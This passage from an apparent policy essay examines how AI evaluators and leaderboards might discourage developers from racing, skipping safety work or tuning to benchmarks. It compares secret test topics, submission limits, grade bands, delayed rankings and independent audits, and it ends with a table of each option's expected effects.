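Offering faster review as a prize would let safer companies release sooner, which could make safety part of the race. But it is also risky because reviewers would have less time to find faults in the winning models.

### Keeping developers unsure what the test covers

Held-out tests seem to work reasonably well against tuning to particular test items, but not against practice on the same kind of task. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue in *Strategic Evaluation* that an evaluator can reduce such practice by hiding which kinds of task it will test.

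Suppose ten kinds of harm matter equally, but an evaluator has tests for only four. If it publishes which four, the developer will work on those and ignore the rest. If it instead keeps the four secret and picks one test at random, a developer who thinks any of the ten could be among them should prepare for all ten, including the six the evaluator can't test.

Secrecy achieves nothing if the developer correctly guesses which four kinds are in the set. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the public's loss from a single round, set by how far the developer's expectations about the test differ from the real importance of each task.

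One randomly chosen task gives a noisy score, so an evaluator would want to use more. But if developers learn which tasks each round contained, they find out faster what the evaluator cares about. In the model, the limit on the public's loss grows in proportion to

$$\frac{m}{m+n}$$

where *m* is the number of tasks the developer has seen and *n* is the number that matter. With 400 tasks that matter and 20 in each round, the limit reaches 20% of its maximum after five rounds and 50% after 20 rounds. With five tasks in each round, it takes 20 rounds to reach 20%, but luck affects each score about twice as much.

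Replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind stops developers from memorising answers, but it doesn't stop them from learning what the test covers. The evaluator also has to find what the test misses, for instance from users' reports of harm, and add tests for it. Truong and colleagues simulated this with tasks based on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, starting with an evaluator that knew about only four of eight skills. Without these corrections, the developer's work drifted further and further from what the public needed, whereas the gap grew for a while and then shrank when the evaluator made them. The worst results came from evaluators that used many tasks per round and rarely updated them.

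These were simulations of a single developer trying to score well on general knowledge and reasoning. They don't show how rivals would react to one another, or whether a secret safety test would lead to more racing. New tests also take work to create. According to the paper, Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

Hiding how much each topic counts towards the total could have a similar effect. Truong and colleagues' paper on public and private benchmarks describes a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which the evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and chooses between them at random. This can work better than publishing the weights if developers dislike risk and know more than the evaluator about which topics are easiest for them.

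The rule for combining test scores also affects tuning. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a leaderboard as an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Suppose model A beats model B by three points on each of five tests. If the publisher averages the scores, B can overtake A by gaining a little over 15 points on whichever test is easiest to tune for. If the publisher counts the number of tests each model wins, B has to overtake A on at least three tests. But counting wins ignores the size of each failure, which is a serious drawback for safety.

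The main drawback of keeping tests secret is that it makes outside checks harder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology shows one way to limit this problem in its tests of face recognition software. According to Truong and colleagues, it often keeps its test images secret even after an evaluation, but publishes detailed results, including differences in error rates between demographic groups. It also has no commercial stake in the outcome. Scale AI, by contrast, runs the private SEAL leaderboards and also sells training data, and the data it sells may resemble its tests.

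### Fewer attempts and complete records

Submission limits target two kinds of tuning: working out hidden answers from repeated scores and picking the luckiest of many versions. Picking the best of two equally good versions instead of the best of ten reduces the expected gain from luck by nearly two thirds. Kaggle's limit of five entries a day didn't stop the Higgs contestant from tuning to the public ranking, so the total number of attempts probably matters more than the daily number.

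A limit on submissions can also reduce safety testing that the public would want. A developer allowed only two submissions might save them for its best versions and miss a fault in an early one. The publisher could avoid this by allowing unlimited private tests on separate items and limiting only attempts at the official score.

Without a limit, regular contests can encourage companies to enter too early. Bornstein and colleagues extended their auction to repeated rounds and found that a developer has a reason to submit a model partway through training, since it might win the prize and loses nothing if it doesn't. They suggest capping the number of entries or holding fewer auctions. But a rule against tuning could also encourage racing, because a company may rush to finish in time if missing one date means waiting months for the next.

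Singh and colleagues proposed that Chatbot Arena publish the score of every version tested. This would let readers correct for companies choosing their best-scoring versions, but it would not limit that selection. The evidence for this rule is mostly statistical, and the rule works only for versions that a company tests with the publisher. A company could still use a private copy of a similar test to choose its best version, then submit only that one.

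Full publication would also reveal a company's unreleased models to rivals, who might then speed up their own launches. Companies might respond by sending fewer unfinished models to outside testers. A publisher could reduce both problems by printing only the number of versions and the range of their scores, with no names or dates.

### Later results and broader grades

To reduce racing, a publisher could send each developer its own score immediately, so that the developer can fix any faults, and publish the full ranking three months later. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, public information about capability could raise or lower the risk, so delaying a capability ranking could help or harm. If only a safety ranking were delayed, companies could still react to a rival's launch.

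Delaying rankings makes them less useful to customers. If companies replace their models every four months, a ranking published three months after launch is useful for only one month. A publisher would also need an exception for serious dangers, which users may have to know about immediately.

Grade bands are meant to prevent the overtaking that Chen and colleagues describe. If every score from 80 to 89 earns a B, a developer with 84 gains nothing by tuning to pass a rival with 85. But a developer with 79 gains a whole grade from one extra point. The pass-mark result applies at each boundary, so developers have no reason to score above one boundary unless they can reach the next. Luck also matters more near a boundary. If measured scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a model whose true score is 79 has a 31% chance of getting a B.

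Bands don't remove competition if their boundaries move with rivals' results, as they partly do in AILuminate. Broad bands can also hide differences that a customer may care about, such as the one between 80 and 89. Once most models have the top grade, the publisher has to make the test harder, as IIHS did for cars. Printing the score and its margin of error next to the grade would show differences within a band, but it would also bring back some of the reward for small gains.

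### Checking what companies did

None of these rules directly measures whether a company has dropped safety work. An independent auditor could check how long the company tested a model, what the testers found and whether anyone acted on the results. The auditor could also compare the tested model with the released one, which would catch a switch like the one with Llama 4.

An audit deters a company only if the expected penalty is greater than the gain from breaking the rules. If a company can gain $3 million by skipping a month of testing, and an auditor would discover this 20% of the time, the penalty would have to be more than $15 million. A publisher can't fine anyone, but it can remove a company from its leaderboard or refuse to test its next model, and either could cost the company more than a fine.

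Audits are expensive and need access that companies may not want to give. An auditor that depends on these companies for future work may be reluctant to report problems. Companies could also tune to an audit as they do to a test, for example by keeping neat records of superficial work.

### How the choices compare

In the table, "measured" means researchers observed the effect in people, companies or AI models, though not in an experiment on AI laboratories and safety rankings. "Modelled" means the effect follows from a mathematical model or simulation, and "conjectured" means it is a reasonable guess.

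| Choice | Racing | Corner-cutting | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test items | Little change (conjectured) | Little change (conjectured) | Small on Kaggle, where hidden items decide the final order (measured) |
| Secret topics, with gaps filled over time | Unclear (conjectured) | Less neglect of untested harms (modelled for one developer) | Less (modelled for one developer) |
| Tune-before-test | Little change (conjectured) | May increase on safety tests (conjectured) | Less, if tuning has diminishing returns (modelled) |
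| Pass mark for release | Continues among companies that pass (conjectured) | Less, down to the required minimum (modelled) | Stops at the mark (modelled) |
| Pass mark with a prize for the safer model | Earlier entries if contests repeat (modelled) | Less, if the score measures real safety (modelled) | More, if tuning is cheaper than safety work (conjectured) |
| Limit on submissions | May cause a rush before each date (conjectured) | May reduce outside testing (conjectured) | Less gain from luck and repeated attempts (modelled) |
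| Publishing every tested version | May increase if rivals learn of new models (conjectured) | May reduce outside testing (conjectured) | Readers can correct for selection (modelled) |
| Delayed capability results | More or less, depending on the race (modelled) | More or less, depending on the race (modelled) | Little change if developers get their own scores at once (conjectured) |
| Grade bands | Less reaction to small changes in rivals' scores (conjectured) | No reward for safety work beyond a boundary unless the next is in reach (modelled) | Less inside a band, more just below a boundary (modelled) |
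| Independent audit | Little change (conjectured) | Less, if detection and penalties are strong enough (modelled) | Less switching of models (conjectured) |
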